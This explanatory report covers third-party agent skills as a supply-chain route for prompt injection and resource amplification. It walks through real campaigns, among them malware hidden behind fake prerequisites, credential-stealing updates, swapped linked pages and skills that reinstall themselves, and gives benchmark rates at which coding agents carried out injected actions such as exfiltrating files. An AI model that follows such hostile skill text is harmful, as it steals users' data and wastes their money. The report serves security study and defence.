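# Third-party agent skills as a supply-chain route for prompt injection and resource amplification

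## How an agent uses skills and what each call costs

An LLM agent is a program that turns some of a large language model's text output into actions, such as opening a web page, running a command or editing a file. An agent skill, or skill, is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that the agent can load to do a particular kind of task. General models often lack the local knowledge a job needs, such as how one company lays out its invoices, and written instructions are an easy way to supply it because writing them takes no programming.

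Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skills format in October 2025 (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). It released the format as an open standard that December. The developer Simon Willison (2025) listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the early adopters and reported that OpenAI added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent, on 20 December. By mid-2026, the standard's website, Agent Skills, listed 37 products, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. OpenClaw, a self-hosted, open-source personal agent, follows the same specification, and its users can install skills from ClawHub, a public registry.

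Many of these skills come from strangers. The agent takes a skill's text as guidance, and the user pays for all of that text the model processes. A skill's publisher (whoever writes it or can change it) therefore has some influence over what the agent does and what the work costs. The extent of that influence depends on how a single request is processed.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent for the top headline on a news site. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives on one call: the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer), a list of the tools the model may use, and the user's request. Because the model cannot open a web page itself, it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a fetch tool and the site's address. The program runs the tool, adds the call and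 the text of the page to the context, and calls the model again. This time the model finds the headline and answers with no tool call, and the program stops.

That cycle is the agent loop. A harder task may take dozens of cycles, and the program continues for as long as the model keeps producing tool calls, unless the developer has set a limit. An agent's control flow is the sequence of steps it takes, including which tools it calls and when it stops. Programmers write the control flow of conventional software in advance, but in an agent the model determines each step from the context, so any text that enters the context can alter the steps that follow.

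The second call in the example contained everything from the first plus the web page, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the program has to send the accumulated text each time. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that old conversation "costs tokens on every message". This increase in text from call to call, as tool arguments and results are added, is called context growth.

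### Tokens, caching and compaction

Providers measure text in tokens, fragments of a few characters each. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page at 25,000 and a research paper in PDF at 125,000. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits it. According to *Pricing*, the tokenizer in Claude 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than the previous one.

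Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate prices. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for long-running coding and knowledge work, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every Claude model on the price list, but an agent usually reads far more than it writes. If the first call for the headline carries 2,000 input tokens and the second, which includes the web page, carries 4,500, the job uses 6,500 input tokens, which cost 2.6 cents on Opus 5.5. The answer adds a fraction of a cent.

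Every model also has a context window, the largest context it can accept on one call. For several current Claude models it is a million tokens. Instructions, skills and task material all use that space and cost money, and the term prompt budget covers both limits. The price per token can also depend on the prompt's length. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, the rate for the entire request is five times higher.

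Prompt caching reduces the cost of repeated reading. The provider stores the start of a prompt it has processed and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. At Anthropic, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of that normal price on most models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5. In the company's own example, a coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input cost falls from 20 cents to just under 5, and the output still costs 30 cents. Cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text.

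When the context is nearly full, the agent frees space by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code does this automatically.

### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file opens with metadata, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters saying what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows and contains the instructions, which can be in any format. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. For example, a skill for finding news headlines might have a description about fetching news, a body that names the site and explains how to recognise the top story, and a script that reduces a page to its titles.

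An agent with fifty skills would waste most of its prompt budget if it loaded all of this at the start. The format avoids that through progressive disclosure, which has three stages:

| Stage | What enters the context | When | Guideline size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name and description of each available skill | Start of the session | About 100 tokens per skill |
| Activation | The body of SKILL.md | When a task matches the description | Under 5,000 tokens |
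| Execution | Reference files, output of scripts | When the instructions call for them | Varies |

The 5,000-token figure is a recommendation, as is the advice to keep SKILL.md under 500 lines. The specification caps the length of a skill's name and description but not its body. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for agent developers, suggests that agents should warn about an overlong name but still load the skill.

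The same guide reports that in most agents the model chooses a skill by reading the list of descriptions and judging whether one fits the request, without keyword matching. Users can also call a skill by name. To load the skill, the model typically calls a file-reading tool, and the body of SKILL.md enters the context as a tool result, just as the web page did. With a skill, the headline job therefore takes three calls to the model: one to request the skill, one to request the page, and one to answer.

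Anthropic's current documentation, *Agent Skills*, describes a similar case. A user asks Claude to extract and summarise the text of a PDF. Claude reads the body of a PDF skill but doesn't open its guide to form filling, because the task involves no forms, so the guide uses no tokens. Claude also runs scripts without reading them, and only their output enters the context. This saves tokens, but as Li and colleagues point out, the agent then acts on a result without having seen the code behind it.

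Once a skill's body is in the context, it tends to stay there. The developers' guide advises exempting skill text from compaction because an agent that loses its instructions halfway through a task gets worse without any visible error. Claude Code restores skill bodies after summarising the conversation, though it truncates long ones and drops the least recently invoked skills if the total exceeds a set limit. A third party's instructions can therefore outlast the user's own wording of the request, which may survive only as a line in the summary.

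### Skills, tools, MCP servers and libraries

A tool is a function with a name and a defined set of arguments, which the program runs when the model calls it. A skill is mostly text about how to do something, and it often specifies which of the agent's existing tools to use. In the example, the skill supplies the address and the rule for picking the top story, and the fetch tool retrieves the content.

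An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in November 2024. Before then, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations. A news agency might run an MCP server with a tool that returns current headlines, and any compatible agent could call it. The server describes each operation and its parameters in a structured form. Li and colleagues argue that this structure preserves part of the boundary between data and instructions, and that skills lose it because a SKILL.md file is free text that can instruct the agent to take any action available to it. An optional field lets a skill's author list the tools it may use without further approval, but the specification does not require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents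 does not.

The closest equivalent to a skill in conventional software is a code library, a package of functions that other programs call. A computer executes a library's code exactly as written, and the documentation is for human readers and has no effect when the program runs. A skill's documentation does affect what happens, because the model interprets it each time the skill is used. That interpretation may vary between runs or between models. What a skill can do also depends on where it runs. Skills on Anthropic's programming interface run in a container without network access, whereas skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A script that fetches headlines would therefore work in Claude Code but fail in the container.

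### Prompt injection, supply chains and amplification

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted party as an instruction, against the user's interest or intent. Suppose the news page contains a sentence telling AI agents to send the user's files to some address. The injection succeeds if the model complies. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers closed by sending queries and user-supplied values through separate channels, so that a value could never act as a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills lack this separation because the author's instructions and the data the skill brings in are all natural-language text, which the model processes in the same way.

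A software supply chain is everything external that goes into a piece of software, including libraries, the registries that distribute them, build tools and updates. An attacker who corrupts one link reaches everyone further down the chain, often through a channel they trust. Skills add links to this chain, and attackers have already used them, including in a campaign with more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. Anthropic tells users to treat installing a skill like installing software, and warns that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if something it depends on changes. OpenClaw's *Skills* calls for treating third-party skills as "untrusted code".

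A hostile skill can do harm without theft or sabotage by making an agent consume far more tokens, time or money than the task needs. This is called resource amplification, and its usual measure is the amplification factor, which is consumption with the hostile skill divided by consumption without it. In the headline job, an honest skill leads to three calls that carry, in round figures, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,500 input tokens, for a total of 10,500. A hostile version of the skill has the agent open three more pages of 2,500 tokens each, one after another, before it answers. The job then takes six calls and 42,000 input tokens, and the user gets the same headline.

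An amplification factor means little unless both the quantity measured and the baseline are stated. Here the factor is 4 for input tokens and 2 for calls to the model. For the cost of input on Opus 5.5 it is about 2.5, provided that each call finds all the earlier text in the cache, because most of the extra input is earlier text reread at the cheaper cached price. Compared with an agent that has no skill, which needed 6,500 tokens, the factor for input tokens rises to about 6.5.

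A publisher can raise these numbers in three ways. A longer skill text uses more of the prompt budget, with the description counting in every session and the body from activation onwards. Instructions can change the control flow by adding steps, each of which usually means another tool call and another call to the model. Script and tool outputs make the context grow, because the program keeps them and sends them again on every later call. In the example, the hostile skill was no longer than the honest one, but its instructions added three steps, and the 7,500 tokens of unneeded pages made each later call more expensive than the one before.

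## How third-party skills reach an agent

A skill can affect an agent only once its folder is in a location the agent searches. Users often install skills from a public registry, but a skill can also arrive inside a shared code repository, and some agents write their own. Outside text can also enter later, through a package or web page that an installed skill relies on. Whatever the route, the agent gives a skill's instructions roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt, according to The Hacker News (2026). The routes differ in who can change the text, when they can change it and how much of the change a user would notice.

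### Public registries

ClawHub hosts skills that publishers upload. Other registries only list folders that their crawlers find on GitHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied the two largest of these, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and report that neither vets what it lists. Whoever controls the GitHub repository behind a listed skill can edit the skill at any time, and the next person to install it gets the new text. Registries have also become too large for anyone to read through. Vercel's registry, skills.sh, has more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.

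Before installing a skill, a user sees its name, its description and usually some sign of popularity, such as a download count. The publisher chooses the name and description and can fake the popularity. In early 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, published a skill with a backdoor as a demonstration and inflated its popularity. Many OpenClaw users then downloaded it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, 2026). Descriptions can also mislead. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from the public documentation. One, named math-calculator, gave an outsider control of the user's machine.

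Installation also tends to be the last time the user is asked for approval. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill then does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration by researchers at Cato CTRL that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could silently download and run ransomware. Once approved, the skill could read and write files and open network connections without further permission prompts.

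In early February 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, The Hacker News reported. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, then added a reporting button, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than three users had reported. Soon afterwards he announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Under the new rules, described in The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub scans every skill on publication and rescans all active ones daily. It approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks those the scan finds malicious.

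A warning still leaves the decision to the user, who may find it difficult. In March 2026, one skill's page on ClawHub carried a notice of "suspicious patterns". According to the notes below it, the skill's request for an access key was proportionate and its lasting presence on the machine was normal for software of that type, but the publisher had not declared the changes the skill would make to the agent's configuration. A user could apply that advice only if they knew what such changes do.

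### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

Sometimes the agent fetches the skills itself. The security company Koi (2026) had an OpenClaw bot that regularly picked up new ones from ClawHub. In Koi's account, written in the bot's voice, the bot asked what these skills contained, and the researcher Oren Yomtov agreed to investigate. Koi's team audited all 2,857 skills then in the registry and judged 341 to be malicious. They attributed 335 of these to a single campaign they named ClawHavoc.

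The campaign's skills came with professional-looking documentation for a plausible tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a summariser of YouTube videos. The documentation listed a prerequisite to install, which was malware. On Windows, it was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On macOS, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The attack required only that a user or an agent follow the setup steps, and it exploited no flaw in OpenClaw.

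Cryptocurrency tools made up the largest group, with 111 skills. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so a user who mistyped the name could install malware instead. Separately, the researcher Paul McCarty reported 386 malicious skills between 1 and 3 February, all of which used the same command server. Users had downloaded one publisher's skills almost 7,000 times. In his published report to Infosecurity Magazine's readers, McCarty said that he had contacted the OpenClaw team several times and that Steinberger had said he was too busy to address the problem. O'Reilly, who had exposed some of the project's weaknesses, then became its security representative.

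Removing a skill did little to stop its publisher. Snyk (2026), another security company, found a fake skill named clawhub with 7,743 downloads on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day, and later that day Snyk found a renamed version by the same attacker. In a wider audit, Snyk put daily submissions to ClawHub at under 50 in mid-January and over 500 by early February. By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, including some that posed as security scanners.

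### Dependencies and data sources

A skill with an honest author can still bring in hostile content. Its instructions may tell the agent to install a package from npm or PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. The package's maintainer, or anyone who takes over the maintainer's account, can then change what the agent installs. If the instructions send the agent to a web page, the page's owner controls what the agent reads there. The package or page can change at any time after the user installs the skill. The files in the skill's folder stay the same, so a user who inspects them won't see the change.

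Liu, Wang and colleagues include account takeover, repository hijacking and dependency confusion among these attacks. In dependency confusion, an installer picks up an attacker's public package because it has the same name as the private one the author meant. In a variant peculiar to language models, attackers register plausible package names that models tend to invent when writing installation commands.

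Attackers can also reach agents through abandoned web addresses that skills still link to. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that the security firm AIR found 925 live skills that loaded packages or prompts from dead links. AIR registered those links and says it took control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. Nobody has confirmed that number, and Sequoia is an investor in AIR. The weakness itself is plausible, since web addresses often lapse and a skill's author may have stopped maintaining the instructions that mention them.

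Attackers also prepare dependencies in advance. Zenity (2026), which sells security software for agents, reports a malicious skill that directed the agent to install an unverified Python package. Following that lead, its researchers found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved and left empty, apparently for later use.

### Local folders and shared repositories

Coding agents commonly read skills from the project they are working on as well as from the user's own folder. A team can keep its skills in the same repository as its code, so everyone who copies the repository gets them. Anyone whose changes are merged into the repository can add or edit a skill, and colleagues receive the change the next time they update their copies. The usual safeguard is a dialog asking users whether they trust a project when they open it. Users answer once for the whole project, often by reflex,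 and may never look at the skills inside.

On a personal machine, any program that can write to the skills folder can add a skill, and so can an agent that follows a malicious skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a study with 131 confirmed malicious skills, describes attackers who use one skill to install other, hidden skills so that they keep access to the machine. Zenity found one skill that had the agent edit its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills without telling the user.

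The public surveys don't show how often this happens in companies or private projects. Liu, Chen and colleagues, for instance, state that their data exclude private repositories, company deployments and skills that people share directly.

### Skills that agents write themselves

Some agents review their completed tasks and turn whatever worked into new skills. No outside publisher is involved, but anyone who can influence the records the agent learns from can influence the skills it writes. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) first tested two earlier attacks that insert a harmful behaviour directly into those records. They succeeded in three of 36 trials. In the others, the learning process rejected the material 24 times and kept only part of the behaviour nine times.

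Their own attack uses only records of tasks that the agent completed correctly. Each record shows the target behaviour where it is appropriate, and the attack leads the agent to generalise it to settings where it isn't. For example, rounding amounts to whole euros suits a summary for managers but would be a mistake in an invoice. The attack had a 95.71% success rate on three benchmarks, and every record passed the checks on whether the task had been done properly.

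The attacker in these experiments could choose which successful tasks the agent learned from and attach notes to them. A stranger who publishes a skill in a registry doesn't have that access, so the result applies mainly to systems that learn from shared or outside records. Users would still find the problem hard to spot, because the skill comes from their own agent and is based on tasks that succeeded.

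### Text that changes after review

On all of these routes, someone may have reviewed the skill before it was used, but that review covers only the files as they were at the time. Most skills are distributed through git, the version-control system GitHub is built on, and installing one often means copying whatever is on the publisher's main branch that day. Many agents update skills automatically, and few agents record a cryptographic hash of the files, which would reveal any changes.

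In a campaign that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, attackers copied real skills on skills.sh and published the copies under similar names. They left the copies clean while installs accumulated, then updated them with instructions to collect access keys, cloud credentials and database logins and send them to the attackers' servers. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills, and includes Zenity's caution that this is the number of downloads, not victims.

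Zenity says it found dozens of malicious skills. More than 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download malware and run it on the user's machine. One malicious skill went undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installs and entered the top 150 of a popular registry. These are the company's own figures, published when it launched AI Total, a free service that runs skills in isolation to see what they do. Download counts are also weak evidence of harm because they can be inflated, as the count for O'Reilly's skill was.

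A publisher can even leave the skill untouched and change only a page it links to. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, the site's mark of approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill benefited from the collection's reputation. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

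The skill directed the agent to setup instructions on a website that AIR owned. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. In the demonstration, the script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

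AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the number to the firm, and The Hacker News points out that no one has confirmed it and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is better supported. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the submission and its review on GitHub and reports that the file was still available on 23 September. Hoppe saw no malicious line in it. The file instructed the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative and to handle installation without bothering the user, which is advice an honest author might give about a new and changing product. Only the web address was wrong, and a reader would have needed to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

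The same weakness applies to a skill's resource use. A reviewer may measure how many tokens the skill uses and find nothing unusual, but the measurement holds only while the linked pages stay the same length and contain the same instructions.

### Comparison with npm and PyPI

Much of this is familiar from conventional software. Typosquatting, or using a name that people will confuse with a well-known one, has troubled npm and PyPI for years, and both ClawHavoc and the skills.sh campaign relied on it. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a related problem, in which someone claims a publisher prefix that users would associate with another organisation. With both packages and skills, an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can send a hostile update to everyone who trusts that maintainer.

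*MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect malicious skills, collects 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attacker hid the malware behind a fake prerequisite. According to the benchmark's analysis, most of these skills are ordinary supply-chain abuse carried over to a new format, but the sample reflects a few large campaigns, so the true range of attacks is probably wider. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, malicious installers make up 41% of the 82 skills that combined a harmless cover story with a hidden purpose.

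The main novelty is that an agent may act on a skill's documentation. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, described in June 2026. A deceptive skill called DeepSeek-Claw led both developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 separate vulnerabilities in their 157 malicious skills. SKILL.md contained 84.2% of the vulnerabilities, and executable code contained 8.5%. In early 2026, attackers mostly used a skill's text as a new way to deliver conventional malware, not to take over the agent's reasoning. In 110 of the skills, the attacker had the agent or user download and run outside code, without trying to override the agent's existing instructions. In 16 others, the attacker tried to override those instructions without having outside code run, and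 in eight, the attacker did both.

A single skill can also have the agent install packages from several registries, using npm, pip (which draws on PyPI), Homebrew (for macOS) or Cargo (for Rust). Each has its own rules about running code during installation, so a user who has blocked installation scripts in npm may still be exposed through the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a package normally enters a project when a developer installs it, whereas an agent loads a skill whenever a task seems to match, which leaves people fewer chances to review it. The skill then works with whatever permissions the user has already given the agent.

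Package registries have had longer than skill registries to develop defences. Many package managers keep a lockfile that stores a hash of each package, so a later installation either produces identical files or fails. Some registries permanently retire the names of deleted packages so nobody can reuse them to reach old users. Skill registries and the agents that install from them have only partly adopted such measures.

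### How many skills are malicious

Published rates run from a fraction of 1% to more than a quarter. Two more surveys help explain the range. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scan of seven registries flagged 620 skills, and manual reviewers confirmed 400 of them. Firmis Labs' *State of AI Agent Security* (2026) covers all of ClawHub in the first quarter of 2026 and, like Koi's audit, is a security vendor's own work.

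| Study | Date | Skills examined | What was counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Malicious behaviour seen at run time and confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
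| Koi | Early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills judged malicious in an audit | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Skills judged malicious in continued scanning | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Firmis Labs | First quarter of 2026 | 40,059 on ClawHub | Any security finding | 6,943 | 17.3% |
| Firmis Labs | First quarter of 2026 | 40,059 on ClawHub | Verified high-severity findings | 89 | 0.22% |
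| *MalSkills* | Published March 2026 | 150,108 in seven registries | Flagged skills confirmed by manual review | 400 | 0.27% |

The gap between 26.1% and 0.16% is mostly due to different definitions, since both figures come from the same two registries, about a month apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless programming and anything that could do harm even if nobody intended it, because their software cannot reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which version of a package it needs. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, many of which do suspicious things for legitimate reasons. Only 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers think strongly suggests malice.

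The Firmis Labs scan shows the same effect within one set of skills. In that set, 17.3% of skills had some finding, but only 0.22% had a verified serious one. Of the 89 serious findings, 59 were exposed credentials, 16 were test material, and 14 (0.03% of the registry) were active malware.

Liu, Chen and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container, with fake credentials as bait, and flagged 762 for their behavior. Two researchers independently reviewed those and confirmed 157. The method misses attacks that take longer or wait for a particular condition. Of 413 unconfirmed candidates the researchers examined further, 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated in time, and 1.9% were attacks they had missed. They therefore call 157 a lower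 bound.

Strictness explains only part of the gap between 0.16% and Koi's 12%. Counting all 4,287 candidates as malicious would raise the rate to only 4.4%, unless the initial search missed many malicious skills. The rest of the difference comes from where and when the researchers looked. Koi examined a small registry with open uploads while a campaign was flooding it with malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of two much larger indexes in January and did not include ClawHub. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the rate in the larger survey.

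Both figures can therefore be right. Koi judged that about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious in early February. In January, about one in 600 on the two indexes could be confirmed as malicious. Neither figure is the probability that a user installs a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people choose. One malicious skill near the top of a leaderboard may reach more agents than hundreds that are rarely downloaded.

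The totals for ClawHub need similar care. Koi's 341 and McCarty's 386 largely describe the same campaign, so adding them would count many skills twice. The security firms SlowMist and Antiy have reported 472 and 1,184. A total can rise because attackers published more skills, because researchers scanned for longer or because they included skills the registry had already removed. Without the number of skills examined, a total also gives no rate. Percentages can also mislead. Ou and colleagues relay a March 2026 statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi had already counted more than 10,700 in mid-February. Cisco may have compared a later count of malicious skills with an earlier registry size.

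These surveys also leave out most resource amplification. Liu, Chen and colleagues define malice through six categories of behaviour, including credential theft, remote execution and hidden functionality. None of the six concerns excessive consumption, and neither do any of the four categories that Liu, Wang and colleagues use. Both studies would probably have passed a skill as harmless if it only sent an agent to three unnecessary web pages, so their rates don't show how many public skills waste tokens, by design or through carelessness.

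## When a skill's instructions count as prompt injection

In ordinary prompt injection, the command appears in an email or a web page, and the agent can ignore it without failing at its task. But users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. It is therefore not obvious whether a bad instruction in a skill is an injection or just part of a bad product.

Three cases help to test the question:

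- A skill for editing presentations has the agent back up each finished file, and the backup goes to the skill vendor's server.
- A skill for setting up a software library sends the agent to the library's documentation page, where somebody has since inserted commands.
- A skill for converting documents has the agent check each result several more times, although the extra checks can't change it.

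The argument that a skill is still an injection channel has four premises:

1. A stranger wrote the text.
2. The agent reads the text as guidance.
3. By installing the skill, the user authorised only its stated purpose.
4. The model cannot reliably tell a step that serves this purpose from a step that does not.

If the first three are true, a hostile step in a skill fits the definition of prompt injection because it comes from an untrusted party, reaches the model as an instruction, and goes against what the user agreed to. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw, also classifies skill injection this way, calling it a "capability-mediated form of indirect prompt injection".

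The fourth premise concerns whether the attack works. If a model could always recognise a hostile step, attackers could still attempt injections, but the attempts would fail.

### Who wrote the text

The first premise is usually true of skills on a public registry and false of skills that users write for themselves. Taken literally, it is too narrow. In the second case, the skill's author is honest, and the hostile text comes from whoever changed the documentation page. In the poisoning attack by Zhang and colleagues, no attacker writes or edits the skill. The premise should be that someone the user has no reason to trust can determine part of what the agent reads as instructions.

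### How much authority a skill has

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and text returned by tools has no authority by default. This helps against ordinary injection, because a command in a web page arrives as a tool result. Skills often rank higher than tool results. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of six coding agents, classifies the descriptions of installed skills as system-level text and the body of an invoked skill as user-level text.

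How a skill's content reaches the model depends on the agent. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, inserts it into the user's message when a keyword triggers the skill. The Agent Skills guide allows the model to open SKILL.md as an ordinary file, in which case the body would formally rank as a tool result. Even then, the system prompt has already listed the skill as something to use for the task.

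Giving all skill text no more authority than a web page would not solve the problem, because the agent would then have no reason to follow legitimate instructions either. Defences that look for instructions hidden in data don't help, because they would flag legitimate instructions as well as malicious ones.

An agent can also read text as guidance without obeying it. *SkillJect* (2026), a study of automated attacks, tested four agents on publicly collected skills that contained malicious instructions. In some runs, the agents used the skill but refused the malicious instruction or didn't carry it out. The second premise is therefore true only in the weak form that an agent will consider following a skill's text when it would not consider following a stranger's email.

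The poisoned page is closer to ordinary injection because it arrives as a tool result, so the model should distrust any commands in it. But the skill sent the agent to that page for instructions, and may also have told the agent to treat it as authoritative, as AIR's demonstration skill did. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration in which content retrieved by a skill led an agent to act outside that skill's declared scope.

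### What installing a skill authorises

A skill's description is too short to list every step. Someone who installs a skill for editing presentations presumably accepts that it will create temporary files and run scripts, even if the description mentions neither. The stated purpose must therefore include the ordinary means of achieving it, and people will disagree about which means are ordinary.

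Whether the backup skill's upload instruction counts as prompt injection depends on disclosure. If the description mentions that the skill stores copies with the vendor, a user who installs it has agreed to the upload. If it mentions only editing, the user has not agreed, and the same line in SKILL.md is an injection even if the vendor never looks at the files.

Authorisation can also depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a proposal for restricting what skills can do, uses the term "task-conditioned over-privilege" for skills whose actions exceed what the current request needs. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a presentation hasn't asked for a backup of it, whatever the skill's description says about backing up edited files.

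The agent's permissions don't settle whether a skill's instructions count as prompt injection. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), which catalogues ways to build agents that use skills, describes a design in which the host software's policy determines which actions are allowed and treats a skill's own declarations only as input to that decision. Such a policy could stop the upload, but it would be less effective against needless checks, which call only tools that the task legitimately requires.

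Needless checks are the hardest of the three cases to classify. A publisher might ask for a second check of a converted document out of caution, or for five out of carelessness. A reasonable test is whether a user who knew what the step did and cost would have accepted it as part of the job. By that test, a second check of an invoice total is probably acceptable and a twentieth is not. Whether the extra checks count as an attack depends on the publisher's motive, but the user pays for them either way. Convergent Detour Hijacking, an attack that adds unnecessary work to a task the agent still completes, exploits this ambiguity.

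### One line in a presentation skill

The backup case comes from an experiment in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, October 2025), which took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server.

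The researchers then asked Claude Code to change a slide. When it requested permission to run Python commands, they chose to allow them and not be asked again. Editing slides normally involves Python, so this approval usually also let the backup script send the presentation off the machine without another prompt. In its closing summary, Claude reported that it had made a backup. Placing the instruction in the description instead of the body made no difference.

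The script failed on Claude's web interface because outgoing traffic could reach only package managers. The researchers changed the attack so that Claude's answer contained a link whose address included a password from the last slide. Opening the link would have sent the password to the attacker.

This was a demonstration without success rates, and it relies on a user who doesn't read the skill and gives a standing approval. Still, it shows how software can fail to reflect the third premise. The user agreed to Python commands for editing a slide, and Claude Code applied that approval to a Python command that uploaded the file.

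*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill of almost the same design among the real-world skills it analyzed. The skill's server address contains the name SkillJect, so it may be a research file that got into circulation. The paper points out that the backup step looks routine in the instructions, and that the script does nothing unusual for a program that transfers files. A reviewer can see the problem only by reading the two together and knowing how sensitive the file is.

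### Success rates in Skill-Inject

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a benchmark with 23 skills and 202 pairs of injections and user tasks. Some injections, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom, are "obvious", meaning that an agent should never carry them out. Others, like the backup, are "contextual" and could be legitimate in some settings.

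Each agent worked in an isolated container, using its developer's own software: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. A separate model then judged from the agent's answer, its files and the commands it had run whether it had completed the user's task and the attacker's.

The benchmark tested the contextual injections under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no policy on the action. In the second, a policy in its standing instructions authorised the action, so carrying it out was correct. In the third, the policy prohibited it. The table shows how often each model carried out the injected action. The last column gives results for the obvious injections, where available.

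| Model | No policy | Authorised | Prohibited | Obvious injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
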